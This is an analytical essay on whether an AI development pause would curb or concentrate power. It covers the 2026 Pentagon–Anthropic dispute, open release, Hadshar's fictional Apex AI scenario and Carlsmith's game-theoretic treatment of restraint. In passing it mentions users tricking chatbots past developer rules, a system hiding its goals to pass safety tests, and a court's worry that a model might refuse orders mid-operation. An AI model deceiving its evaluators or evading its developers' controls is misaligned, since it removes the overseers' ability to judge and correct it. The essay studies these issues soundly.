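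The talks reportedly failed on this point. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data, including location and browsing histories. Anthropic offered instead to let the National Security Agency use its models on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. These are press accounts of private negotiations and don't prove that the department planned to watch everyone. But two civil liberties organisations were concerned enough to file a court brief on how much data the department and other agencies collect and what AI tools could do with it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

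On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk". The label allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. Amodei said the government had never before applied it to an American company. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

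OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It claimed to have secured every safety term Anthropic had wanted, and more. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, noted that OpenAI compared those terms to the terms of any other contract when it explained what would happen if the government broke them.

Anthropic sued under two laws, with different results. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government, writing that it could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026),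 the majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. The government had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority also held that the law did not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

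The majority found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not to punish the company's speech. In an earlier order, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same court had said the impetus was Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. So even on the reading most favourable to the government, Anthropic lost the business because it wouldn't drop its limits on those two uses.

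In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

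### How much a supplier's refusal is worth

Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of the disputed uses, but a rival was ready to sign the same day. Buying from several suppliers, as the Forethought researchers recommend, protects well against a coup planned by one of them. But it also lets the government more easily replace a supplier that refuses a dangerous request.

The appeals court's ruling complicates another Forethought remedy, training AI to refuse unlawful orders. The court accepted a model's past refusals as evidence of a security risk. In a filing covered by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior officials from administrations of both parties argued that no company can keep its safety commitments if the department can apply the label over any safeguard it dislikes.

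The government's case is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. An army needs tools that work when it gives an order. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court thought it enough to support the designation that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. A safeguard in a company's contract also lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, so Anthropic could drop its exceptions next year without asking anyone.

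A statute would last longer. If Congress required a warrant before agencies could buy or analyse bulk records on Americans, the rule would bind every agency, whichever AI model it used. Amodei says members of both parties already oppose doing this without one. Such a law would do more to limit the surveillance in this dispute than a pause could.

### What a pause would leave running

The dispute was about a model that was already on the Pentagon's networks. A halt to new training in January 2026 would not have affected it, since pause proposals generally let existing models keep running, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does. Facial recognition would be even harder to restrict with a pause, because it is a narrow application that the draft leaves legal. Chinese police could have kept buying it, and their suppliers could have kept improving it.

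Reading everyone's messages probably wouldn't need a new model either. If each of 340 million Americans sends and receives 5,000 words a day, and a small language model reads a million words for 15 cents, reading all of it would cost roughly $255,000 a day, or $93 million a year. The same work would take about 14 million people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. The price and the word count are my assumptions, but even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be $9.3 billion a year, which a large government could afford.

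Encryption and warrant requirements now protect most people's messages by making them hard for the government to obtain, and a pause wouldn't strengthen either. The inference-only proposal might even make it cheaper for the government to read messages with AI, because the supply of computing power for surveillance would keep growing while training was paused.

Surveillance with today's models is possible under both a race and a pause, so its risk cancels out when the two are compared. Davidson thinks AI adds eight percentage points to the risk of a coup. If an elected leader using existing AI accounted for a quarter of that, a pause could affect at most six points.

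### What a pause might prevent

Checking the people an AI model flags costs more than having the model do the reading. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand every day in a country of 340 million, it would flag 340,000 innocent people a day. If each case took an officer an hour to check, the government would need 42,500 officers working eight-hour days on nothing else. Without them, it would have to ignore most of the flags or punish people without checking. A government that has to win its cases in court cares about these mistakes, though a dictatorship that only wants its citizens to be afraid may not.

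More capable AI could remove this limit by doing the checking itself. It could go through a suspect's records, interview the suspect, compare the answers with what other people had said, and draft the charge or issue the fine. The leader Davidson describes, who investigates every opponent for every minor offence, would need something like this.

Unreliability is probably the main obstacle to automating enforcement. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that frontier systems weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. An AI that decides whom to arrest can make mistakes that are nearly as serious, though a government might tolerate them more easily. Further training tends to make models more reliable, so a pause would probably keep people involved in enforcement for longer.

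This benefit shrinks as the pause is delayed. Today's best models could already do part of the checking, and each new generation released before a treaty takes effect will do more. The draft treaty would also let governments adapt existing models to police work, within its cap on further training. Pause advocates who cite surveillance should therefore focus on enforcement without officers. The fear of being watched is easier to explain to the public, but most of it concerns surveillance that a pause would not stop.

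### The case for keeping democracies ahead

Amodei also fears AI-powered tyranny but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He opens his statement on the Pentagon by saying he believes democracies must use AI to defend themselves and defeat their autocratic adversaries. In an essay on the dangers of AI, he describes a possible worldwide dictatorship that could see everything anyone did. He worries especially about the Chinese Communist Party, which already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

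On this view, an autocracy that got the most powerful AI first could use it to make its rule at home unbreakable and then dominate countries without an equivalent. Democracies should therefore get it first, equip their armies and intelligence services with it, and deny their rivals the chips they need to catch up. Anthropic has acted on this view. Amodei says it was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

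The two exceptions that Anthropic wanted are part of the same argument. A democratic lead protects freedom only if the leading country remains a democracy, and Amodei accepts that some uses of AI would undermine the values it is supposed to defend. The events of 2026 made that condition less secure. The government punished a supplier that insisted on limits, but the supplier could still sue, winning in one court and losing in another, and former officials criticized the government in public. Such challenges would not be possible in China. But these protections come from American courts and politics, and having better AI than China does nothing to maintain them.

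The argument for an American lead is strongest when the threat comes from abroad. Such a lead would do little for Chinese citizens, who Amodei himself says are most likely to suffer from the party's use of AI for repression. The police forces that Beraja and colleagues studied bought their software from Chinese companies, and an American lead in frontier models wouldn't have stopped those sales. Export controls on chips might slow the next generation of such tools, and the two camps agree on them, since they are also a standard part of proposals for a pause.

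### How pause advocates answer

Pause advocates can reply that a government's repression of its own people doesn't prove it plans to attack other countries. If the United States builds AI weapons to stay ahead of a China that mainly wants to hold on to power, Chinese leaders will see those weapons as a threat and build their own. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other and both can end up less safe. Aguirre expects the last stage of such a race to bring sabotage or war.

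They can also ask how large the lead would have to be. If it is only about six months, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates, a country hoping to use it would have to act before its rivals caught up and would have little time to test whether its systems were under control.

The strongest answer to Amodei's argument for a democratic lead is that a joint pause would bind autocracies too. He argues that democracies need the lead because they can't trust their rivals to stop, but a treaty with inspections is meant to make trust unnecessary. His argument is therefore much stronger against a unilateral pause than against a verified one, and in September 2026 he himself called for the industry to slow down. Supporters of a lead would reply that an autocracy can cheat more easily than a democracy because it has no free press to expose a secret project. Inspectors would have to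 make up for that, and nobody has yet tested whether they can.

Each side tends to leave out some of the risks of its own position. Suppose, for illustration, that an autocracy has a 20% chance of winning an open race and then dominating everyone else. If a democracy wins in the other 80% of cases, and Davidson's 10% risk of a coup applies to the winner, that adds eight percentage points, for a total of 28%. People who argue for keeping the lead usually count only the 20%. A treaty would carry less risk of tyranny if the combined risk from successful cheating, abuse by the enforcer and ordinary political decay were below 28%. Belrose's estimate of the risk from the enforcer alone is at least that high.

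## Company monopoly and the dispute over open release

Amodei's argument is about which country should lead in AI. In the United States, companies build the leading systems, and one of them could end up with more power than the government that is supposed to regulate it. Pause advocates count such a monopoly among the authoritarian dangers of a race. Two 2023 essays treat the danger as equally serious, but neither concludes that governments should stop AI development.

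Quintin Pope's *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse* (2023) was part of the September debate that Belrose cited in support of her warning about tyranny. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) came out that July. Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, thinks safety rules could create a company monopoly.

### Why Pope expects AI to centralise power

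Pope thinks AI centralises power because it is easier to control than people are, and because rich organisations can build better versions of it.

A company can offer its staff money or threaten to sack them, but only with an AI can it rehearse a conversation hundreds of times on the same subject, because it decides everything the system sees and can reset it after each attempt. It also chooses the training data, decides which behaviour to reward, and can edit the system's internal workings, which it could never legally do to an employee. Pope writes that spending $50 million to make one person perfectly obedient would be a poor investment, but spending it on an AI would be well worthwhile because the company can run many copies.

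Users regularly trick chatbots into breaking their developers' rules. Pope argues that a model mostly obeys whoever worked on it last, so these users are simply taking their turn at controlling it, which doesn't mean that AI is hard to control. If so, a would-be monopolist couldn't safely replace its staff with AI agents that any clever customer could redirect.

Pope argues that AI becomes more capable when developers give it more computing power, so being rich is one of the best strategies. OpenAI began as a non-profit and changed its structure to raise the investment it needed. At present wealth buys intelligence only indirectly, because rich people have to hire intelligent people, who may refuse or leave. Pope expects governments, companies and wealthy individuals to buy loyal intelligence directly, and he thinks societies probably can't recover once power is concentrated beyond a certain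 point.

Pope suspects that AI no more capable than GPT-4 may be enough for some of the worst authoritarian abuses, since such a model can already search citizens' messages for forbidden opinions. If he is right, a pause that leaves the models of 2026 running would come too late to prevent them. In his other example, an organisation trains a model to imitate how one particular person learns, searches for a sequence of messages that changes the model's beliefs, and then sends those messages to the person. Nobody had built such a system when he described it in 2023, but he thought developers could do so without going beyond GPT-4's abilities.

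He expects future AI to be controllable largely because each OpenAI assistant up to GPT-4 followed its training more reliably than the one before. He gives much less attention to systems far more capable than the people testing them. If the trend doesn't hold for those systems, the richest company gets an AI it can't direct, and the danger is misalignment rather than monopoly.

### Pauses that spread power and pauses that freeze it

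Pope thinks regulation can either increase or reduce centralisation. In his view, a pause that bound all the leading laboratories equally would very likely reduce it, because others could catch up. A pause that bound only half of them would probably increase it, because the other half would pull further ahead. He also tentatively expects slower progress in chips to help smaller organisations, since large ones gain the most from extra compute.

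The rule Pope fears most would create an approval panel with wide discretion. If everyone who wanted to adapt an AI to a new purpose had to convince officials that the purpose was appropriate, the officials could veto anything they disliked, and ambitious politicians would fight to control the panel. The panel would also have a reason never to accept that anyone had solved alignment, because it would then no longer be needed. Pope would limit such a body to narrow safety questions with objective measurements. The technical body in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has partly objective limits, counted in chips and FLOP, but it also decides which research to forbid, which takes judgement.

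The draft treaty would also preserve the leading companies' advantage for as long as it was in force. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but lets companies keep models already trained above that limit. A newcomer couldn't train an equivalent model, and the ban on better algorithms would stop it from catching up that way. Pope considers rules that lock in unequal access to the best AI among the riskiest.

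Setting the limit at the frontier would let followers catch up, but it would also give more people access to the strongest models, which the institute wants to avoid. Governments could instead require the leaders to sell access to their existing models to everyone, including competitors, on equal terms. That would require no new training. Open-weight models published before the treaty would also narrow the gap, because anyone could keep using them.

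### Howard's case against licences

Howard was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to build them. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as a computer maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use its machines to email a blackmail threat. He concludes that a developer can meet a strict standard only by keeping the model to itself and offering the public a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

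People with the full model then have a large advantage. They can retrain it for new tasks, study its internal workings and use it to help build its successor, while customers get whatever the company allows. Everyone who wants power will try to get the full version. Some will train their own, some will steal a copy through bribery or blackmail, and others will seek jobs at the companies or in the department that regulates them. Howard thinks the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. He expects the strongest models to end up with the rich and the unscrupulous, and he doubts that anyone could undo this peacefully.

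Licensing lets a few organisations carry on while most stop, so the gap between them can widen every year. The ban that If Anyone Builds It argues for would bind governments too, so nobody would pull further ahead. Howard's objection becomes relevant again when the ban ends, if the enforcer then chooses which company may continue.

Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead of who may build it. Courts would hold people liable for harm they cause with a model, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. Developers could publish their models freely. He compares this to giving everyone an education and a vote, which also meant trusting ordinary people with power. He argues that most people aren't criminals, so most users of a powerful open model would be making things or helping to stop the few who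 misused it.

Howard claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But a company can use its own model long before offering it to anyone else. The plotters in Davidson's scenarios work with systems that the public never sees. To enforce rules on use against such plotters, regulators would have to inspect what companies do with their private models, which would bring back much of the oversight that Howard distrusts.

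His advice not to hurry also relies on a 2023 analysis that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. A legislator who thinks it could arrive within a decade can't wait as long to see how society responds.

### Whether open release spreads power

Aguirre doubts that publishing models would do much against monopoly. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he observes that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. But Howard notes that nearly every website runs on open-source software, usually on Linux, so open software won the market for servers even though it lost the one for personal devices.

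Aguirre also warns that users can remove the safety measures from a published model. He wants governments to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI and then share out the benefits of weaker systems. His suggestions include public or non-profit developers, payments to the people whose data trains AI, public shareholdings in AI companies, and assistants with a legal duty to serve their users' interests.

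The cost of training is a stronger reason to doubt open release, although critics of corporate power make this argument more than pause advocates do. *Open for Business* (2023) accepts that openness lets more developers examine, adapt and audit large models, but it doesn't give them the resources to build one from scratch, which is when developers make many of the most important choices. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that published weights are useless to most people without the capital, chips and engineers to run and adapt them, and calls for public institutions to fill the gap. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also rejects the claim that open models break up oligopolies. He would hold them to the same legal standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research.

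Konwinski (2026), who supports openness, acknowledges in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new version of a frontier model now costs billions of dollars in total. Frontier-scale compute is increasingly scarce, and the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get any.

Pope's essay contains the best answer to this. Running a model costs far less than training it, so once one organisation has paid to develop a skill, many others can use it cheaply. A company that overcharged its customers or cut off its critics would lose some of them to services built on open models. This protection depends on somebody rich continuing to publish good models, though not on everyone being able to train one. If the companies that publish their weights stopped, the available open models would become more outdated every month. Open release therefore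 reduces companies' power over today's users much more than their power over future AI development.

Scott (2026) complains that the rival open letters about open and safe AI both avoid the questions of who will own the technology and whether the public has any right to refuse it. Licensing, open release and a race can all leave those decisions to the same few companies.

### The market in 2026

Howard estimated that GPT-4 may have cost about $100 million to train. He argued that even the smallest of 2,000 large companies on a global ranking could afford that. The company had annual revenue of $7 billion, so the training would have cost 1.4% of its revenue. A $2 billion model would cost 29%, so considerably fewer companies can afford to train their own now than when he wrote.

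The hardware costs even more than that. At 2025 prices, the 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a large data centre would cost about $6 billion, before any other expenses. Investors are still willing to pay. Asia Times reports that stock market listings could value companies like Anthropic and OpenAI at over $1 trillion.

Several companies have kept up despite the cost. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it was already seeking terms from three other American developers. Chinese developers are close behind, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Users also have wide access to open models. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* counts two million on the hosting site Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop, though those are far less capable than frontier models.

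Followers stay close partly because it is cheaper to repeat what someone else has done. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to the estimate that the draft treaty's authors cite. If costs fell at the same rate, a capability that cost $2 billion to reach would cost about $670 million a year later and $74 million after three years. Meanwhile, advancing the frontier gets more expensive. This combination favours a few rivals at the front and wide access to slightly older systems, which is roughly what the market looked like in October 2026.

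The strongest functions are the exception. In September OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Howard predicted this split between full access for a few and a safer service for everyone else, but he expected regulation to cause it. OpenAI did it without a licensing law, in a country whose government has refused to slow AI by regulation. Avoiding regulation therefore doesn't prevent the split. The restriction may well be wise, but the company decides who gets the tools, and voters have no say.

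A four-month lag protects against monopoly only while progress continues at its present pace. Suppose the leading company automates its research and speeds up tenfold, while its rivals carry on as before. In the four months they need to reach its current position, it makes the equivalent of 40 months of progress at today's rate. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever companies keep to themselves. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) raises the concern that, as systems get bigger and more expensive, the few who can afford them may capture all the economic value, although the essay doesn't treat this as inevitable.

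The case for expecting a monopoly therefore rests on a forecast about automated research, not on the current market. If the forecast is right, a pause that began while several rivals remained would stop one of them from pulling away. A later pause would be much less useful, because the winner would keep its lead throughout. 80,000 Hours points out that a developer with no rivals would have less pressure to skimp on safety, so a competitive market, which protects best against tyranny, may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

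### When open release invites a crackdown

OpenAI's restriction on its hacking tools may not work for long. If the four-month lag also holds for hacking, and nobody removes that ability before releasing a model, an open model will have similar skills by early 2027. Tech Policy Press notes that open models have no single kill switch, and that two developers can turn the same model into completely different products, one of them for scam calls.

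This gives pause advocates another argument against relying on openness. Suppose a published model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The government couldn't recall the model, so it would have to watch the people who might use it, perhaps by inspecting laboratories and monitoring what people ran on their own computers. Voters who had just lived through an attack would probably accept this. Open release would have produced the police powers that Howard and Barnett fear, whereas limiting training a few years earlier would have intruded on far fewer people. The commenter who answered Hadshar's profile made a similar prediction about governments that try to stop ASI from spreading.

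Howard's answer is to secure the weak points that attackers could exploit instead of restricting the models. He writes that if desktop DNA printers turned out to be dangerous, securing all of them would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. AI that can find a vulnerability for an attacker can also find it for a defender.

He is probably right about threats that depend on a few specialised machines. His answer is weaker when the ingredients are common, or when defenders must fix thousands of old systems before an attacker breaks into one. He also assumes that defenders get enough time, but they get no head start if everyone receives the model on the same day.

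Aguirre would restrict what developers may publish, much as governments restrict details of nuclear weapons and explosives. A milder restriction would be a delay, with developers giving new capabilities to defenders first and publishing them once the worst security holes were closed. This is compatible with Pope's argument, because he worries about extreme gaps in access that last a long time, and a wait of some months needn't create one. But whoever decides when a capability is safe to publish would need the narrow, measurable criteria that Pope wants for his panel.

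### Concentration without a seizure of power

Ordinary citizens could have little influence even if several companies compete. In a profile about the risk of concentrated power without a coup, Hadshar explains how this could happen even if every company obeyed the law.

Part of the process is economic. Governments now need healthy, productive workers who pay taxes and don't go on strike. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, officials would have less self-interested reason to look after everyone else. Hadshar's interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours compares this to oil-rich autocracies, which can live on oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes. Wealth would also become more useful to its owners. Billionaires today struggle to turn money into labour because people have particular skills, refuse some jobs and work badly in very large groups. Anyone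 with enough compute could copy an AI worker and use the profits to buy more compute.

The other part is confusion. Hadshar expects events to move too fast for people to follow without AI to filter the news, and the companies selling the filters would have an interest in what their customers believe. She concedes that people would stop using AI advisers that were obviously unreliable, so she worries more about slight biases that nobody notices. She is more concerned about these biases affecting journalists and judges, who are supposed to catch abuses, than the general public. Companies with better AI could also lobby each member of Congress with arguments and offers designed for that person.

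Her profile illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. After it automates AI research in 2029, the government merges American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would put 60% of the compute for American AI under one company, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control but don't need to.

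This scenario is fictional, and according to the profile, researchers have studied the part about public understanding least. The profile also gives reasons to expect power to stay spread out. Voters, journalists and most rich people would lose from extreme concentration of power, and they would have time to resist it if AI progress is gradual. Cheap AI could also help large groups organise. Having several competing suppliers would help too, because a journalist could put the same question to different companies' systems and compare the answers. That wouldn't expose a bias the companies share, such as a preference for light regulation of AI companies.

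In December 2025, Hadshar told Qureshi that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond the systems of the time. She would expect moderate concentration, within the historical range. Pope thought GPT-4 might already be enough for extreme concentration. If Hadshar is right, stopping development would prevent most of the danger from gradual concentration, but little of the surveillance that today's models make possible.

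But her remark was about systems that never improve. A temporary pause would only postpone the problem, and its value would depend on how people used the time. Hadshar wants legislators, courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive's, along with better public tools for checking facts and more widely distributed compute. She also warns that stronger government oversight makes it harder for a company to take power but easier for an official to do so. A pause would stop the gap between companies and everyone else from growing while lawmakers arranged this wider access, but they could start without one.

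## Joe Carlsmith's 2026 analysis of who decides when development resumes

Someone has to decide when a temporary pause ends, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty doesn't settle who. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, takes up the question in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He supports slowing AI development when safety requires it, and he expects that humanity will need some slowing to survive if alignment turns out to be hard. But his "most salient concern" about such efforts is that they could concentrate power dangerously. He writes for himself, not for Anthropic, which is one of the companies whose AI development a pause would stop.

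### Stopping development and approving it

Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" to mean halting development and "green-lighting" to mean approving the next step once it is safe enough. Some pause advocates plan only for the halt and put off approval until the situation is stable or scientists broadly agree. He thinks they may quite soon need a way to approve development.

His reason is algorithmic progress, which would also erode the draft treaty's limits. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, an evader with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the evader with a tenth might need between 1.4 and 3.9 years. A shortage of research chips might lengthen these times, and AI that does research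 could shorten them.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. As the controls weaken, somebody has to decide whether the legal projects may move forward before the illegal ones overtake them.

Carlsmith expects the decision about when to resume development to come up repeatedly. He draws on the responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to having certain safety measures in place before each new level of capability. Applied to a whole country or the world, this would require a body to approve every step up to superintelligence. The design is sensible for safety, but nobody could promise to dissolve the body after a few years, and Pope feared a panel with that kind of open-ended tenure.

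### When waiting stops being worth it

The approving body also needs a standard for deciding when development can resume. Carlsmith weighs the benefits of another year of delay against its harms. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from misalignment by more than 0.1 percentage points. If only people alive today count, the wait has to cut misalignment risk by about 0.75 points, because roughly 0.75% of them die each year. He thinks the early years of a pause would easily meet either threshold, but he criticises advocates who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before lifting it.

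Carlsmith leaves tyranny out of this calculation, and including it makes the justified pause much shorter. Suppose that misalignment risk starts at 20% and each year of research removes a fifth of what remains, so the first year removes 4 points and the second 3.2. If the only risk of waiting is the 0.1% yearly background risk, the pause is worth extending for 17 years. If the enforcing institution also has a 1% chance each year of becoming a lasting tyranny, the pause is worth extending for six years. Belrose's 35%, spread evenly over twenty years, is 1.75 points a year and would justify only four years.

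These figures are based on the assumption that resuming development carries the same risk of tyranny whenever it happens. Preparation might reduce that risk, which would justify a longer pause. But Carlsmith points out that power could easily become more concentrated while people wait, even though technical knowledge rarely gets worse.

### One company, one country

A single company can slow down without anyone's permission. If it is ahead, it can spend its lead on safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for the others to use. Neither choice gives anyone new power over others, so neither raises much concern about tyranny. However, a company with a four-month lead can gain only four months for safety work, and the companies still racing remain as dangerous as before.

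A government can slow all the companies in its territory at once. Carlsmith wants an AI company to submit a safety case, a detailed argument that its next system won't cause a catastrophe, and wants it to be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party has certified the case. He would make the standard at least as demanding as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

The regulator builds no AI. Carlsmith compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without making any or forcing manufacturers to merge. He is responding to Dean Ball, a critic of pause proposals who seems to argue that restraint implies centralised development because people learn about safety by building AI. In this scheme, companies can keep building under supervision, compete with each other, and show their secrets only to officials who have no product to sell.

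Officials could abuse the power to approve or refuse development. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that they can use an administrative label against a company they have quarrelled with. Carlsmith replies that governments already regulate new technologies all the time. That is true but incomplete. A company can at least sue if a domestic regulator rules against it, but that safeguard is only as strong as the courts, and domestic rules don't apply to laboratories abroad.

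### Why international approval pulls power to the centre

Between rival states, the separation between the regulator and the developer breaks down. Carlsmith's argument has several steps.

Judging whether a new system is safe may require knowing how its developers built it. An American company can show its methods to American inspectors with some confidence that the methods won't reach a competitor. An international body would employ Chinese inspectors, or people secretly working for China, so the US government would assume that anything it showed them would leak. China would assume the same about the Americans. If each government also suspects the other of running secret projects on hidden chips, it would expect leaked methods to strengthen those projects and shorten the pause.

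No neutral party can decide when development resumes, because nobody has authority over the United States and China the way a national regulator has authority over companies. The governments then have three main options, and Carlsmith finds a serious problem with each. They could share their methods freely, but the leader would give up its advantage in algorithms and the separate national efforts would nearly merge into one project. They could approve nothing, but then they would just be waiting for the controls to fail. Or one country or coalition could impose the pause on everyone else while approving its own development, but this requires military dominance and would leave it with the best AI.

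Evaluators might learn something useful by testing a finished system without being told how its developers made it. But a system that hides its goals is most likely to pass such a test, so they would lack the evidence they need most, which is how it was made. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted verification or more neutral evaluators might offer an option between this kind of testing and full disclosure, but he doesn't claim to have found one.

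Policing adds to the pressure for centralisation, because algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years after joining the treaty banning such weapons, which had no effective means of verification. He writes that to be confident nobody anywhere is doing forbidden AI research, governments would need a surveillance apparatus that is "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than anything chip controls require.

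Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about verification. They argue that a project to build ASI would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from a country's ordinary economy, and that verification has worked under those conditions. Their argument fits a secret government programme with its own data centres, but it fits much less well in 2026, when the companies closest to ASI also sell AI to the rest of the economy and train both on the same machines. Inspectors could probably find a giant training run, as Carlsmith agrees, so the disagreement matters more for the small teams that improve algorithms between runs.

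Carlsmith does not think this proves that a pause would raise the overall risk of tyranny. He notes that unrestrained development also concentrates power, and that a pause could give countries time to build checks and balances. He calls the direction of the effect "quite unobvious" for some kinds of restraint, and he warns people who want a pause for alignment reasons not to assume that it also helps with concentrated power.

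### A race that neither side has to run

How much policing a pause needs depends partly on how much each side wants to cheat. Carlsmith uses an example with two countries to show that the AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, though people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

If your country builds ASI first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world that follows. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the world. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the result lies between the two countries' preferences.

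This comparison uses Carlsmith's extinction risks and invented scores for the outcomes: 0 for extinction, 0.6 for a world led by your rival, 0.8 for a shared world and 1 for a world led by your country. It also assumes that each side has an even chance of winning if both rush.

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 90% × 0.8 = 0.72 | 40% × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Rush | 50% × 1 = 0.50 | Average of 0.50 and 0.24 = 0.37 |

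If its rival rushes, a country does better to rush too, because 0.37 is better than 0.24. If its rival holds back, it does better to hold back, because rushing would add 40 points of extinction risk for a somewhat better world. Mutual rushing and mutual restraint are both stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

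In such a game, expectations can fulfil themselves, because a government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat gives the rival a reason to rush. Carlsmith also mentions the possibility that both countries' systems could independently cause extinction. In that case, the chance of surviving a race that both finish is 50% × 40%, or 20%. Rushing against a rival that also rushes then scores 0.16, compared with 0.24 for holding back, so holding back is better whatever the rival does.

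According to *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel and colleagues similarly found in a formal analysis that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests under specific conditions. Whether those conditions hold today is a separate question.

Mutual restraint can fail because of what leaders believe. A leader who thinks ASI carries a 2% risk of extinction, whoever builds it, would value rushing alone at 0.98 and mutual restraint at about 0.78, and so would rush. Carlsmith accepts that one such government is enough to prevent mutual restraint, because it wouldn't want even a treaty that bound everyone.

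### Adding tyranny to the example

The example leaves out the possibility that the pause itself ends in tyranny. Suppose, as in the earlier comparisons, that lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction and that the two don't overlap. If the enforcing institution has a 20% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, the chance of a good outcome under mutual restraint falls from 90% to 70%. The score is then 70% × 0.8, or 0.56, which is still higher than the 0.50 for rushing alone. At Belrose's 35%, the score falls to 0.44, and each country would do better to break the pause.

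Rushing has its own risk of tyranny, because somebody in the winning country could use ASI to seize power. Including it gives a general rule. Mutual restraint is stable as long as

*t* < 0.9 − (0.5 − *r*) / *J*

where *t* is the risk of tyranny under the pause, *r* is the risk of tyranny if your country rushes and wins, and *J* is the score for a shared world. The table gives the highest value of *t* at which restraint remains stable, first with no risk from rushing and then with 10%, Davidson's estimate of the risk of a coup in the United States.

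| Score for a shared world | Limit if rushing carries no risk of tyranny | Limit if it carries 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (who leads doesn't matter) | 40% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 27.5% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | Never stable | 10% |

How much a country dislikes sharing the future matters more than Davidson's ten points. A government that regards a rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction has little reason to accept a shared world, and even a harmless enforcer won't keep it in the pause. The argument that democracies must stay ahead, whether or not it is true, therefore makes a pause harder to sustain.

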